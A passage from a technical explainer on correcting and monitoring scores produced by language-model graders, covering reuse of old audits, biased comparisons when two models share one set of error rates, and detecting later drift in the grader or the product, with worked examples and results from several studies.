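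In their experiments, the multiplier also stayed mostly below the limit. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, they scored one model using another model's answers in place of the answer key. On MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's preferences between chatbot responses with those of experts. With pass/fail verdicts, the multiplier exceeded two only when the leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the multiplier in every case, and brought it slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the grader.

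An evaluator can exceed the limit when grading is much easier than answering. For example, a program that compares a final number with a trusted key may make far fewer mistakes than the model. Stratified sampling can also break the theorem's conditions within a group of answers, but in the experiments it rarely more than doubled the value of the labels. The theorem covers any cheap source of labels, so the same limit applies to crowdworkers who are less reliable than the model they grade.

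Whenever the theorem's condition holds, r² is at most one half, and Rogan-Gladen with a fresh random audit is then no more precise than the human labels alone. The correction is only worth using on such models if the error rates come from a cheaper source than a fresh audit, usually an old one.

### Borrowing from an old audit

A large old audit can produce a narrow interval around the wrong score. The old audit with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 84% put this workload's score at 74.9%, when the true score was 60%. If that audit had covered 4,000 answers, 2,400 of them correct, the 95% interval would run from 73% to 77%. The interval accounts only for random sampling error in the two samples, so a larger old audit would narrow it without moving it closer to the true score.

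Several methods try to take something useful from old labels without relying on them completely:

| Method | What it takes from old data | What must hold | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Labels, weighted to match the workload's visible features | Answers with the same features get the same errors, and the old data contain enough of each kind | None |
| Calibration with a check | A rule that turns grader scores into expected true scores | The rule's errors average zero on the new model | A small sample |
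| Constrained maximum likelihood | Limits on sensitivity and specificity | The current rates lie within the limits | A random sample |
| Transfer-calibrated PPI | A model that predicts the true label | The new labels are a random sample of the workload | A random sample |
| Hierarchical model | Error rates from several audits | The new workload is like another draw from the same collection | None, though they help |

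Weighting old labels by subject or length, or correcting each group separately, fixes only differences in the mix of visible groups. Another method weights each old response by how much more likely the new model would have been to write it than the old model was. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The weighted estimates ranked pairs of systems correctly 38% of the time, and 47% after an adjustment to stop a few responses from dominating, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

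A low effective sample size is the usual warning sign, but after the adjustment the weights were even enough to keep the effective sample size above 80% of the number of responses. However, only 19% to 49% of the old system's output resembled a new system's typical responses, meaning that it fell in the range that covers 90% of the new system's own output. Weighting cannot recover information about answers that the old data don't contain.

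**Calibration with a check.** Landesberg and Narayan had more success by generating new responses and reusing only the relation between grader scores and true scores. Using labelled responses from one system, they fit a rule that predicts the true score from the grader's score and, optionally, the response's length. They then collect a few trusted labels for each new system and subtract the rule's prediction from each label to get a residual. The average residual across all of a system's responses equals the error in its estimated score. If the sample average is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the evaluator keeps the rule. Otherwise, the evaluator refits it or declines to report a score.

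This approach ordered 94% of pairs correctly on average, and 99% with trusted labels on 5% of the prompts. The rule passed the check on a copy of the original system, a "premium" system and one with a different prompt. It failed on a system deliberately made unhelpful, whose labels were 0.31 lower on average than predicted. Intervals that treated the grader's raw scores as the truth never contained the true value in 50 runs, while intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the rule contained it about 95% of the time. But the trusted labels came from GPT-5, not people, so the experiment tested whether a cheap grader can replace an expensive one.

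A small check can also miss a large error. For pass/fail labels like those in the audit of 200, the residuals would have a standard deviation of about 0.42. With 50 labels, the average residual would have a standard error of 6 points, and a real error of 10 points would pass the check about 60% of the time. The evaluator could instead add the average residual to the estimate, which turns the method into a form of PPI. This removes the bias but widens the interval, and it is the safer use of labels the evaluator already has.

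Shen and colleagues use **constrained maximum likelihood**, which fits the true score, sensitivity and specificity together but keeps sensitivity and specificity within limits. The limits are 75% credible intervals calculated from the current labels. For the audit of 200, they would be about 86% to 92% for sensitivity and 50% to 62% for specificity. The ordinary maximum-likelihood solution already lies inside them, so the score stays at 59.9%. The limits matter when a small audit and the workload's pass rate would pull the estimated rates towards implausible values. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% without stratification.

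Taking the limits on the error rates from an old audit can bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues leave this kind of transfer to future work, but their theory shows that if the limits fix the error rates at the wrong values, the bias does not disappear as the samples grow. In the example, fixing sensitivity at 90% and specificity at the old 84% gives an estimate of 74.3%. The 200 new labels, 60% of which are "correct," lower the estimate by only half a point, because the formula weighs them against 10,000 verdicts whose error rates it treats as known. Limits from an old audit therefore need to be wide enough to include any error rates that the current labels make plausible.

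**Transfer-calibrated PPI.** *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, September 2026) starts from a predictor trained on other data and uses new labels to learn a correction to it. Cross-fitting tests each correction only on labels that were not used to train it, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the old predictor is bad. The method then chooses separate weights for the old predictor and the correction, and either can be zero. In large samples, it is therefore at least as precise as PPI++ or the labels alone.

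The gains depend on how regular the old predictor's errors are. When a model trained on 2011 bicycle rentals was used to predict demand in 2012, the method with 100 labels reduced mean squared error by 86% relative to the labels alone, and PPI++ reduced it by 79%. The improvement was slight for language models. With 500 labels on Chatbot Arena, the method reduced the error by 3.5% and PPI++ by 0.4%. On MT-Bench, both reduced it by about 7%. With fewer labels on Chatbot Arena, both had higher error than the labels alone, partly because the task there was to estimate the strengths of 20 models at once.

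**Hierarchical models.** An evaluator with several old audits can measure how much the grader's error rates vary between them. A hierarchical model treats each audit's error rates as draws from a common distribution, estimates its centre and spread, and treats the new workload as one more draw. Suppose five large audits measured specificities of 84%, 78%, 70%, 61% and 57%. Their average is 70% and their standard deviation is 11 points. An 80% prediction interval for the next specificity, which allows for the small number of audits, runs from 51% to 89%. With a sensitivity of 90% and the pass rate of 71.4%, the true score would be between 55% and 76%.

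Unlike an interval calculated from a single old audit, this one accounts for how much the grader's behaviour varies. With five audits, though, the 95% interval for specificity would run from 36% to 100%, so in practice the result depends heavily on what the evaluator assumes about the spread. The statistical model also assumes that the new workload does not differ systematically from the audited ones. If each audit covered a stronger AI model than the last and specificity fell each time, the next value is likely to be below 57%, and a statistical model that ignores the order of the audits would overestimate it.

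### When no new labels can be had

Sometimes the answers are confidential or the experts are unavailable, and the evaluator has only a pass rate and a belief about the error rates. A single corrected score then gives a false impression of precision. It is better to calculate the score at each end of the plausible range of error rates and report both results. Suppose the evaluator trusts the sensitivity of 90% but thinks that specificity could be anywhere from 50% to the old 84%. The true score is then between

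(0.714 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.90 − 1) = 53.5%

and

(0.714 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.90 − 1) = 74.9%

If sensitivity could also be anywhere from 85% to 95%, the range widens to 48% to 80%. The lowest score comes from combining the lowest specificity with the highest sensitivity, and the highest score comes from the reverse.

These ranges have no probability attached, so they are not confidence intervals, and the midpoint is no more likely than any other value. The true score may lie outside a range if the assumed limits are wrong. The evaluator should publish those limits with the range and say what they are based on, such as the lowest specificity seen on models of similar strength. If the pass rate comes from a sample of a larger stream of answers, sampling error widens the first range by about 2 points at the lower end and 1 point at the upper end.

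The same equation can show how much a particular claim depends on the error rates. At 90% sensitivity, the model scores above 70% only if specificity is above 72%. A reader who doubts that the grader catches more than 72% of this model's mistakes should also doubt the claim that it scores above 70%. The claim that the model scores above 50% is much safer because it holds throughout the first range.

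The first range is 21 points wide. About 80 randomly chosen answers with trusted labels would give a 95% interval of the same width without the grader.

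## Comparing two models with one set of error rates

Evaluators usually score a model to compare it with another, but auditing the grader separately on each model's answers is expensive. At 200 labels per model, ten models need 2,000. If the evaluator audits the grader once and reuses the measured sensitivity and specificity, 200 labels cover all ten models, and an eleventh needs only the grader's verdicts. This shortcut assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model's answers.

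### From unequal error rates to a biased comparison

Call the audited model A and the new model B. If the audited rates hold for both, the difference between their pass rates is J times the true difference:

p_B − p_A = J·(θ_B − θ_A)

The Rogan-Gladen estimate of the difference is therefore the raw difference divided by J. Now suppose that on B's answers the grader's sensitivity is higher by Δq1 and its specificity is higher by Δq0. B's pass rate then changes by

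δ = θ_B·Δq1 − (1 − θ_B)·Δq0

and the corrected difference becomes

(p_B − p_A)/J = (θ_B − θ_A) + δ/J

For example, the company's grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75% on model A. Model A gets 60% of answers right and has a pass rate of 67%. Model B gets only 56% right, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the grader's specificity is 60% and B's pass rate is 70.8%. The raw scores put B ahead by 3.8 points and the shared correction puts it ahead by 5.4, but B is actually 4 points behind.

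Applying the same correction to both models divides their raw difference by J. When J is positive, this never changes the sign of the difference, so it cannot fix a wrong ranking. The correction makes the raw difference larger, whether or not that difference is real. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, writes the error of the raw difference as δ − (1 − J)(θ_B − θ_A). If the models are far apart and δ is small, the second term dominates and correcting helps. For example, a J of 0.70 shrinks a 30-point gap to 21 points in the raw scores. If the models are nearly equal, the raw error is about δ and the corrected error is δ/J, so correcting increases the error.

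Changing the formula doesn't avoid this problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when PPI++ uses another model's labels, its estimate is unbiased only if its weight λ equals 1/J, which makes it the same as the Rogan-Gladen formula.

### Simulations of unequal graders

Fiedler simulated two models 5 points apart, with a grader whose sensitivity equaled its specificity on each model. One set of simulations fixed the difference in J between the models at 0.05 and varied J. The shared correction's 95% intervals contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate J, and did so less often as J fell. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided much of the shared correction's bias but were very noisy at low J. The coverage of PPI++ with labels from each model stayed close to 95% at every J tested.

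The other set fixed one model's J at 0.3 and increased the gap. Even with no gap, the raw difference was misleading, since a J of 0.3 shrinks a 5-point difference to 1.5 points. By the time the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true value less often.

The same difference in error rates biases the comparison more when J is small. When sensitivity equals specificity, the bias δ/J simplifies to ΔJ·(2θ_B − 1)/(2J), where ΔJ is the difference in J. For a model that is 75% accurate, a ΔJ of 0.05 adds 1.6 points to the comparison if J is 0.8 and 4.2 points if J is 0.3. A ΔJ of 0.3 adds 25 points if J is 0.3. For a model that is 50% accurate, the bias is zero because the changes in sensitivity and specificity cancel.

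### Biology: the better model appears to lose

Fiedler then tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice questions. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the graders were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Each grader saw a model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and judged whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the true labels.

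A random third of the questions served as the audit and the rest as the workload. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma 3 an unlabelled challenger. These are the graders' J values on each model:

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
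| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to +0.02) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to +0.08) |

On the biology workload, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a difference of +4.8 points. The estimates of that difference, in points with 95% intervals, were:

| Estimate | Labels | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
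|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | 0 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | 239 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | 478 | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | about 240 | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, twice the labels | 478 | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

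The shared correction reports with apparent confidence that the better model is far worse. With Mistral Large, Gemma 3's pass rate was 69.9%, and Qwen's error rates turn that into

(0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / 0.383 = 24.5%

which is 52 points too low. The main cause is sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 31B also passed 74.6% of Gemma 3's, so the cause may lie in the answers and not in either grader. One possibility is that Gemma 3 sometimes wrote too little reasoning to support its answer once the letter was gone.

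Auditing each model separately for the Rogan-Gladen correction removes the false confidence, but the result is useless. At a J of 0.09, a one-point error in Gemma 3's pass rate becomes an error of about 11 points in its corrected score, and the interval for that score runs from 0% to 100%.

PPI++ ranks the two models correctly but overstates the difference between them, and three of its four intervals miss the true value. This looks like bad luck in the random split. The published error rates imply that Gemma 3 answered 193 of the 239 audit questions correctly and Qwen 163, a gap of 12.6 points, compared with 4.8 on the other 478 questions. If the models disagree on 20% to 30% of questions, chance produces a split that uneven about 3% to 7% of the time. PPI++ relies mostly on the audit labels when the grader is weak, so its estimates reflect the larger gap in the audit. The estimates for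 both graders use the same labels, so their similar overestimates are not two separate failures.

### Mathematics: a tie that looks like a difference

In mathematics the models were almost tied, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points. J was moderate, and both intervals for its difference included zero. An evaluator who checked only those figures would probably have gone ahead with the shared correction, with these results:

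| Estimate | Labels | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | 0 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | 430 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | 860 | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| PPI++ | 430 | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

The shared correction divides Mistral Large's false difference of 4.6 by 0.52, which nearly doubles it to 8.9. Fiedler calculates that the mismatch in error rates accounts for 5.4 points of the 7.3-point error in Gemma 3's score and attributes the rest to sampling noise in the audit.

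The study also covered law and engineering, making eight combinations of subject and grader. In all eight, the raw difference was closer to the true difference than the estimate from the shared correction was. PPI++ intervals using the same number of labels contained the true difference in seven of the eight.

But a raw difference can be accurate by luck. In law, Mistral Large gave the two models 72% and 70% when their true scores were 33% and 31%. Both scores were 39 points too high, so the difference between them was almost exactly right.

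The case study used two small models and one random split per subject. Hiding the answer letter made grading harder than usual. If an answer reached the right letter through bad reasoning and the grader marked it wrong, the study counted that as a grader error. These J values are therefore probably lower than an ordinary audit would find.

### Why an interval that includes zero does not prove equality

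Fiedler proposes reporting the difference in J between the two models with an interval, and treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for using one set of error rates for both. Six of the eight intervals included zero, but in four of those six, the shared correction's interval still missed the true difference between the models.

One reason is that an audit can be too small to detect a harmful difference. The interval for Mistral Large in mathematics includes zero, but it also includes a J that is 0.25 lower on Gemma 3. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a similar example, in which an automatic scorer checked responses to six kinds of prompt for unsupported claims. Its overall F1 score was 0.92, but its rate of false flags ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between prompts. A statistical test still failed to reject equal rates (p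 = 0.11), because each kind of prompt had only 20 to 38 responses without an unsupported claim. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference takes about 292. On 300 matched cases, one prompt raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, which came from another language model.

The other reason is that J depends only on the sum of the two error rates, so a change in leniency can leave it unchanged. If sensitivity rises by 10 points and specificity falls by 10, J stays the same, but δ is 10 points whatever the true score. In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, and its sensitivity was 5.5 points higher. The interval for the difference in J included zero (−0.25 to +0.04), but the shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points when the true difference was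 1.2.

Separate intervals for the two rates would have been a warning. The interval for specificity in engineering ran from −25 to −7 points, and the interval for Mistral Large's sensitivity in mathematics ran from −10 to −2. An interval for δ/J is even more useful because it is in the same units as the comparison, so the evaluator can check whether the plausible bias is small compared with the reported difference.

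### New versions of the same agent

Li tested shared rates in a more typical setting, where developers compare a new version of a coding agent with the previous one. Li used 20 pairs of public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which runs tests to decide whether an agent has fixed a real software problem. Three graders (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol) judged the fixes to 250 problems without seeing the test results.

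The raw difference between versions was wrong by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases. J was low, with medians of 0.19 to 0.38 depending on the grader, and 35% of the corrected scores had to be clipped to the range 0% to 100%. Noise alone explains part of the increase. In simulations where the graders treated all agents alike, correcting multiplied the error by 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

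Some of the apparent grader errors may be faults in the tests. A separate language model disputed the test result for 23% of a sample of fixes that had failed the tests but that most graders had accepted. It did not do so more often for stronger agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain why the graders' errors differed between versions.

The harm from sharing error rates depended on the grader and the tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5, which graded only part of the SWE-bench data because of an outage, the average error rose from 3.5 to 5.2 points. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web-browsing tasks with expert labels, sharing raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. It did more harm on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, where it made all 16 comparisons worse. The average error was 28 points for airline tasks and 46 for retail tasks, about four times the error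 of the raw difference.

An agent's habits can change a grader's error rates. In tau-bench's retail conversations, GPT-4o scored 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the benchmark's check of the final database, but 17.8 points above it when GPT-6 Sol was the grader. The written policy forbids agents to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation and GPT-4o much less often. The database check doesn't test for this rule, but GPT-6 Sol cited it in 32% of its rejections of Claude conversations that had passed the check, and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o conversations that had passed. The grader was arguably right about the policy, but it applied a rule that the benchmark's score doesn't include, and an audit on GPT-4o would not have revealed how much this affected Claude's results.

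### When sharing can be justified

The research that makes sharing error rates look safe, including the work of Lee and colleagues, mostly assumes that the rates are stable. Collot and colleagues also assume this and list it among their limitations. They simulated 100,000 choices between three graders ranking five models. Choosing the grader with the highest J found the best grader 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. Each simulated grader had the same error rates on all five models, so the result supports using J to choose a grader but doesn't show whether real error rates are stable.

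Collot and colleagues also recommend including several models' responses in the labelled set. This helps only if the evaluator reports error rates separately for each model. If the rates are averaged, the correction only divides the raw difference by an average J. In the biology study, pooling both models' labels would give Mistral Large a J of 0.23 and a corrected difference of −54 points.

Some information carries over between models. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) adjusted two graders using labels from some AgentRewardBench agents and tested them on an agent left out of the adjustment. The adjustment reduced the error of the predicted probabilities by 0.037 for one grader and 0.052 for the other. This is compatible with Li's finding on the same benchmark, because an adjustment can improve predictions for single answers on average and still be too inaccurate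 to measure a gap of a few points between two agents.

Correcting each model separately can also make a ranking less accurate. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena by their corrected win rates. With 10% of the comparisons used as the audit sample, correction raised the share of trials with a fully correct ranking from 0% to 37% when Gemini 3 Flash was the grader. It lowered that share from 86% to 46% for GPT-4.1, whose raw verdicts already ranked the models well. With a 40% audit sample, correction raised GPT-4.1's share from 61% to 75%.

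Fiedler suggests using part of the labels for a pilot audit of every model before deciding whether to share one set of error rates. The pilot can need many labels. Suppose the company's grader, with its sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 75%, marks two models that are each about 60% correct, and the evaluator wants to show that sharing biases the comparison by no more than 2 points. Even if the two models' measured error rates turn out identical, the 95% interval for the bias, δ/J, is that narrow only with about 4,100 labels per model. With about 4,600 human labels per model, the evaluator could measure the difference between the models to within 2 points without the grader. The pilot needs (1 − r²)/r² times as many labels as this direct comparison, where r is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true labels. If sensitivity were 90% and specificity 56%, the pilot would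 need three times as many.

A pilot audit therefore saves little or nothing on the comparison it covers. It is useful if the evaluator can reuse the result, for example when a developer has found stable rates across several versions of a model and expects the next version to make the same kinds of mistakes. Sharing error rates is also safer when the grader is nearly perfect, or when the gap between the models is larger than any plausible δ/J. If two new models differ from the audited one but resemble each other, most of the bias cancels, so the shared correction gets the direction of the difference right but its size wrong.

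For close models, Li recommends labelling both models' answers to the same randomly chosen tasks and applying PPI++ to the difference. The grader saves few labels because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. With 80 labelled tasks from SWE-bench, the 95% interval was 14.9 points wide using labels alone and 14.2 with PPI++. If two versions' results differ on 25% of tasks and their true scores are 5 points apart, about 780 labelled pairs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference on future tasks without a grader, and about 610 with a grader as informative as those on AgentRewardBench.

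An evaluator who cannot collect that many labels can decline to rank the closest pairs. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of graders for task-oriented agents, the best single grader misordered 31% of nearly equal pairs, and averaging four graders gave the same error rate. Leaving out pairs whose gap was within sampling noise cut the error rate to 15% on the rest.

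## Detecting later changes in the grader or the workload

A score that is right when published can be wrong a few months later. Developers update the product, users ask different questions, and the grader's model provider may replace the model without notice. An evaluator who keeps grading new answers can track the pass rate, the grader's verdicts on a fixed set of answers, and fresh human labels. The first two require no new human labeling, but neither shows whether an unchanged grader has started to make different errors.

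### What each signal can show

If the pass rate moves by more than sampling noise, something has changed, but it could be either the answers or the grader.

An anchor set is a fixed set of answers with human labels that the grader re-marks regularly. The answers and labels stay the same, so if the verdicts change, the grader must have changed. (Language models can give different verdicts on the same answer from one run to the next, so the evaluator should first mark the set several times to see how much the verdicts normally vary.)

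Fresh labels on a random sample of current answers measure both the true score and the grader's current error rates. The three signals respond to different changes:

| What has changed | Pass rate | Verdicts on anchors | Fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or fewer answers are correct | Moves | Stay the same | New true score, old error rates |
| The grader | Usually moves | Usually change | New error rates |
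| The kinds of mistakes in the answers | May or may not move | Stay the same | New error rates |

With a pass/fail grader, the evaluator should track correct and incorrect anchors separately. Suppose half of the anchors are correct, and an update raises both sensitivity and specificity by 5 percentage points. The grader's pass rate rises by 5 points on the correct anchors and falls by 5 points on the incorrect ones, so its overall pass rate stays the same even though J has risen by 0.10.

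### Tests that use only the grader's verdicts

Lipton and colleagues propose a shift test that needs no new labels. It compares the distribution of a classifier's outputs on the original data with the distribution on the new data. They prove that if label shift holds and the confusion matrix is invertible, the two output distributions are equal exactly when the true categories have the same shares in both sets. For a pass/fail grader, the test compares two pass rates, since a change in the true score changes the pass rate by J times that amount.

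The test can detect small changes. In the earlier workload, the pass rate was 71.4%, and the grader had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 56.5%. With 10,000 verdicts in each of two months, a difference of 1.3 points in that pass rate is significant at the 5% level. At a J of 0.465, this corresponds to a difference of 2.7 points in the true score. If the evaluator compared the new month with only the 200 audited answers, the pass rate would have to move by about 6 points to be significant. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, the test did nearly as well as one that used the true labels, and it was more powerful with better classifiers.

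Online label-shift methods re-estimate the share of each class as new data arrive. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that identifies wild animals from sensor data, where the mix of species changes with the season. In each round, the paper's method applies the original model to a small unlabelled batch and uses the original confusion matrix to correct the share of outputs in each class. For a pass/fail grader, this is the Rogan-Gladen correction repeated for every batch.

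Small batches make the estimates noisy. With 100 answers, the pass rate has a standard error of 4.5 points, which becomes almost 10 points in the estimated true score after dividing by J. Bai and colleagues note that an estimated share can even be negative. They want to keep a classifier accurate, so they use each estimate to adjust the classifier gradually. They also run several versions with different settings and combine them, because nobody knows in advance how fast the shares will change. An evaluator who wants a score must similarly choose how many weeks to average over, since using more weeks reduces the noise but delays the detection of a real change.

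Both methods assume that the mix of answers stays the same among the correct ones and among the incorrect ones. If either mix changes, the pass rate can move when the true score hasn't, or stay steady while the true score falls.

### A steady pass rate and a falling score

In the same workload, the grader catches 95% of easy errors and 40% of subtle ones. Suppose that a product update removes some of the easy errors but introduces more subtle ones:

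| Share of all answers | At the audit | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 60% | 50% |
| Easy errors | 12% | 6.5% |
| Subtle errors | 28% | 43.5% |
| Correct answers that pass | 54% | 45% |
| Incorrect answers that pass | 17.4% | 26.4% |
| Pass rate | 71.4% | 71.4% |

The true score has fallen by 10 points, but the pass rate is unchanged because extra false passes have exactly replaced the lost correct ones. Specificity has dropped from 56.5% to 47%, and the share of passes that are correct from 76% to 63%. The shift test detects no change, and an online method still estimates the true score at 60%. The anchors show no change either, because the same grader program gives each one the same verdict as before.

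The evaluator would detect the fall by labeling new answers, but not always right away. If the evaluator labels 200 random answers before the update and 200 after it, a 10-point fall will be statistically significant only about half the time.

### "Who Drifted": separating the grader from the product

*Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, June 2026) combines an anchor set with a monitor of the product's scores. A cheap language-model grader scores every answer, and a stronger one scores a random sample. The main monitor raises an alarm when the combined scores suggest that quality has fallen. The alarm could also mean that the strong grader has become stricter, so in the main set-up that grader re-scores one anchor, picked at random from a set of 200, after every five answers.

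Each anchor check gives a gap between the grader's score and the human one, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

g = (grader's score − human score + 1) / 2

Before monitoring starts, the evaluator calculates the average gap over the whole anchor set, g0. The monitor then places a series of imaginary bets that the grader has become stricter. It begins with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each check by

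1 + λ(g0 − g)

The stake, λ, depends only on earlier checks and is small enough that the wealth never becomes negative. If the grader hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the wealth doesn't tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α (Ville's inequality), however often anyone looks. A second series of bets, with the sign reversed, tests whether the grader has become more lenient. With five scoring criteria and two directions there are ten series, so raising an alarm only when one of them reaches 100 keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 10%.

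Suppose g0 is 0.50 and the grader's scores fall by 0.25, which lowers g to 0.375. With a stake of 1 and no noise, the wealth grows by 12.5% per check and passes 100 at the 40th check.

Ordinary significance tests lack this protection when repeated. An evaluator who runs an independent test at the 5% level every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Yitao Li writes that the usual industry practice is to test even more often, running a z-test on the most recent observations every time a new one arrives.

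The attribution rule depends on which alarm comes first:

- If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is that nothing changed.
- If the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of answers after it, the verdict is that the grader changed.
- If only the main monitor raises an alarm, or the anchors' alarm comes later than that, the verdict is that the product changed.

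The set number of answers is called the guard window. The wait is needed because a stricter grader also lowers the product's scores, and the main monitor may react first.

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated assistant responses, and on TL;DR, a set of human-rated summaries. Each run had 1,200 answers with any change after the first 300, and there were 60 random runs for each condition:

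| Result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New model version detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the grader (guard window of 300) | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, repeated z-tests | 75% | 67% |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, betting method | 3% | 3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 240 of 240 for the stricter prompt on TL;DR, but its table lists 120 runs.)

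The version change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. On HelpSteer2, the typical alarm came 498 answers after the change. A separate comparison that leaves out alarms raised before the change gives a detection rate of 97%, so two of the 60 alarms were probably early. The method did much worse with fewer anchors, catching the change in only 7% of runs with 50 anchors and a check every 20 answers. It never attributed the version change to the product, but this was an easy test of attribution because the main monitor detects only falling scores and a more lenient grader raises them.

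The stricter prompt is the better test. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs with a guard window of 50 answers, and in 10 with a window of 300. With a wider window, the evaluator must wait longer before concluding that the product has got worse. The number of anchor checks also affects how often the rule makes this mistake. When Li made the scores artificially stricter and used 50 anchors with a check every 20 answers, the rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the grader had changed.

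In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also got worse. The rule is designed to report only the grader change in that case, so 53 of the 110 correct attributions left a real fall in quality unreported. When the rule reports that the grader changed, the product may therefore have got worse too.

### How far these results reach

The 60 runs on each dataset were different random streams built from the same 1,498 items, all with the same version change. The method caught this change reliably, but the runs are weaker evidence of how well it would catch others. Both datasets contain short texts scored on rating scales, all the graders were Gemini models, and the falls in product quality were simulated. The method hasn't been tested on pass/fail verdicts, long agent logs or mathematical proofs.

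The anchor monitor also tracks only average scores. On the correctness criterion in HelpSteer2, the two Gemini versions gave different scores to 30% of responses, but the average moved by less than 0.01. If the versions had differed only on that criterion, the monitor would probably have missed the change. The monitor also pools all topics, so it is weaker at detecting a change that affects only one topic, such as computer code. If people's standards change, the old human labels will no longer be correct, so Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time.

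The attribution rule has no category for an unchanged grader that makes new errors. Its main monitor treats the strong grader's scores as the truth. In the product update example, those scores would stay level, so the rule would indicate that nothing had changed. If the product's new mistakes were easier to catch, the scores could fall and the rule would attribute the drop to the product, even if its true score was the same.

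### Why a newer grader needs its own audit

When the anchors show that a grader has changed, continuing to publish is risky because the newer model may not be a better grader. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the AI safety proposal that experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

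Almost all the models in the test scored within two standard deviations of chance. An evaluator who switched to Opus 5 or GPT-5.6-Sol because of its general results would have had little evidence that it could do this job.

With 92 pairs, the test is too small to rank the models. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, and a 10-point difference between two models could easily be chance. But the results are a good reason not to infer a grader's accuracy on a particular task from its general ability.

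The researchers' labels are also uncertain, though Baig and colleagues took care over them. Researchers initially agreed with each other 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and the study kept only their strongly held judgements, and to 77% for proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one reader estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

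The mix of pairs also affected the results. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. An evaluator choosing between proposals for a single project would need an audit made up of same-question pairs.

### A working schedule

The following schedule would suit a company that marks 10,000 answers a month and publishes a score. The numbers are starting points, and a company that uses the score to decide whether a product is safe to release needs more labels.

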